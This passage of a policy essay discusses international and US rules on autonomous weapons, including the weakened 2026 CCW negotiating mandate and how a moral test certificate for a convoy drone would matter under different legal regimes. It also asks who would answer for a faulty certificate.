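International rules won't settle this question soon. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. At their review conference in November 2026, a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028.

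Little of this plan survived, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text had been reduced to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference agreed to this wording without settling whether the instrument would be legally binding.

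Løvold clearly wants a treaty and considers the result a failure. The mandate could still lead to a binding protocol, but Russia or the United States could block one at a later meeting. For now, the mandate doesn't ban the convoy drone, require a human to supervise it or set a standard for testing it, so the law that applied to the drone before the conference still applies.

States that want stronger rules could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly set clear rules but fail to bind some of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

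### A ban, human control or a performance standard

A complete ban on autonomous weapons would make a pass legally irrelevant, just as showing that a chemical weapon hits only soldiers doesn't make it lawful. Under a narrower ban, some of the test results would matter. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for instance, recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects can't be predicted well enough. Good trials might show that the convoy drone is predictable, but its orders also allow it to attack groups of soldiers. The army would have to remove that permission, and lawyers would have to decide whether attacking a truck with a driver in it counts as targeting an object or a person.

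Under a duty of human control, whether a passed test permits deployment depends on what the human has to do. If a pilot must approve each strike, the drone may not fire by itself even with a perfect score, though the score could help the pilot decide how far to trust the software's advice. If an operator only has to be able to stop an attack, the drone may fire without approval, and testers need to check whether the operator can step in quickly enough. The operator should easily be able to do so if the drone follows the trucks for six minutes before firing, but may not have time to press a stop button if it fires two seconds after finding them.

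A passed test has more influence under a duty to ensure "appropriate" human judgment, because officials could decide that a drone with excellent results needs less supervision. This could be reasonable on an empty road, where the tests resemble the mission, but it would be a serious mistake if the results came from written dilemmas.

Certification is easiest to justify under a performance standard, such as Cummings's rule that a weapon must attack legitimate targets significantly better than humans would. A comparative moral Turing test could help show whether a weapon meets that standard if it used accurate accounts of what the drone did, included enough independent cases and failed any machine that committed a grave wrong. An ordinary pass wouldn't be enough, because a machine can pass by doing no worse than humans.

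Even if the drone met such a standard, the law would still apply to each attack. If the officer knows that the hospital has just taken in evacuees, she has to reconsider the mission regardless of the drone's earlier test score.

Current American policy requires realistic testing and has a flexible requirement for human judgment. A good test record could therefore help the drone get through its reviews, even though passing the test has no legal status of its own.

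### Who answers for a wrong certificate?

No public body has the job of setting a moral test for weapons. In the United States, the Pentagon would probably set it. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* discusses how NSPM-11 places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Military experts know far more about missions than most outsiders, but they work for the organisation that wants the weapon. Publishing the standard, as Kelly's bill would require for its benchmarks, would at least let others find its flaws.

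The manufacturer builds the software, so it would have to run many of the early tests, but someone else should run the final ones. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command shouldn't run them, because its mission is to build up unmanned forces quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want the command to begin operating by October 2027. The operational test office is a more natural choice because it is separate from the people who buy and use the weapons, provided it still has enough staff.

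Suppose a drone is certified as misidentifying fewer than one ambulance in 1,000. The testers ran no trials at dusk, when the real figure is one in 50, and the certificate omits this. An officer relies on the certificate and sends the drone out at dusk, and it destroys an ambulance with four people inside.

The officer is the easiest person to blame, because commanders at every level remain personally accountable for their obligations under NSPM-11 (Small Wars Journal, 2026). But she had good reason to trust the certificate, and courts generally convict people of war crimes only if they acted deliberately or at least recklessly. Punishing her would also do little to improve future certification.

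The official who signed the certificate is more to blame, because he should have asked which conditions the tests left out. If he lied about the results, he may have committed a crime. If he was only careless, he might lose his job or face military discipline, but no rule specific to moral certificates sets a penalty.

Suing the manufacturer would also be difficult. American courts often protect military contractors from claims over design faults if the government approved a reasonably precise design, the product matched it, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A certificate could help the manufacturer show that the government had approved the design.

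A company might instead refuse to let the military use its AI for a task the company considers unsafe. But NSPM-11 tells agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. The order is widely seen as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. There is good reason not to let a company decide which lawful missions an army may carry out, but the order also gives suppliers a financial reason to keep quiet when they doubt their own model is good enough.

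A state is responsible under international law if its forces carry out an unlawful attack, and it may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. But the victims' families may not receive any, because the main American law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims that arise in foreign countries or from combat.

A certificate would be more useful if a named official had to sign it, list the conditions that the tests didn't cover, and suspend it when reports from the field contradicted it. The Senate committee's proposed collection of failures and near misses could supply those reports.
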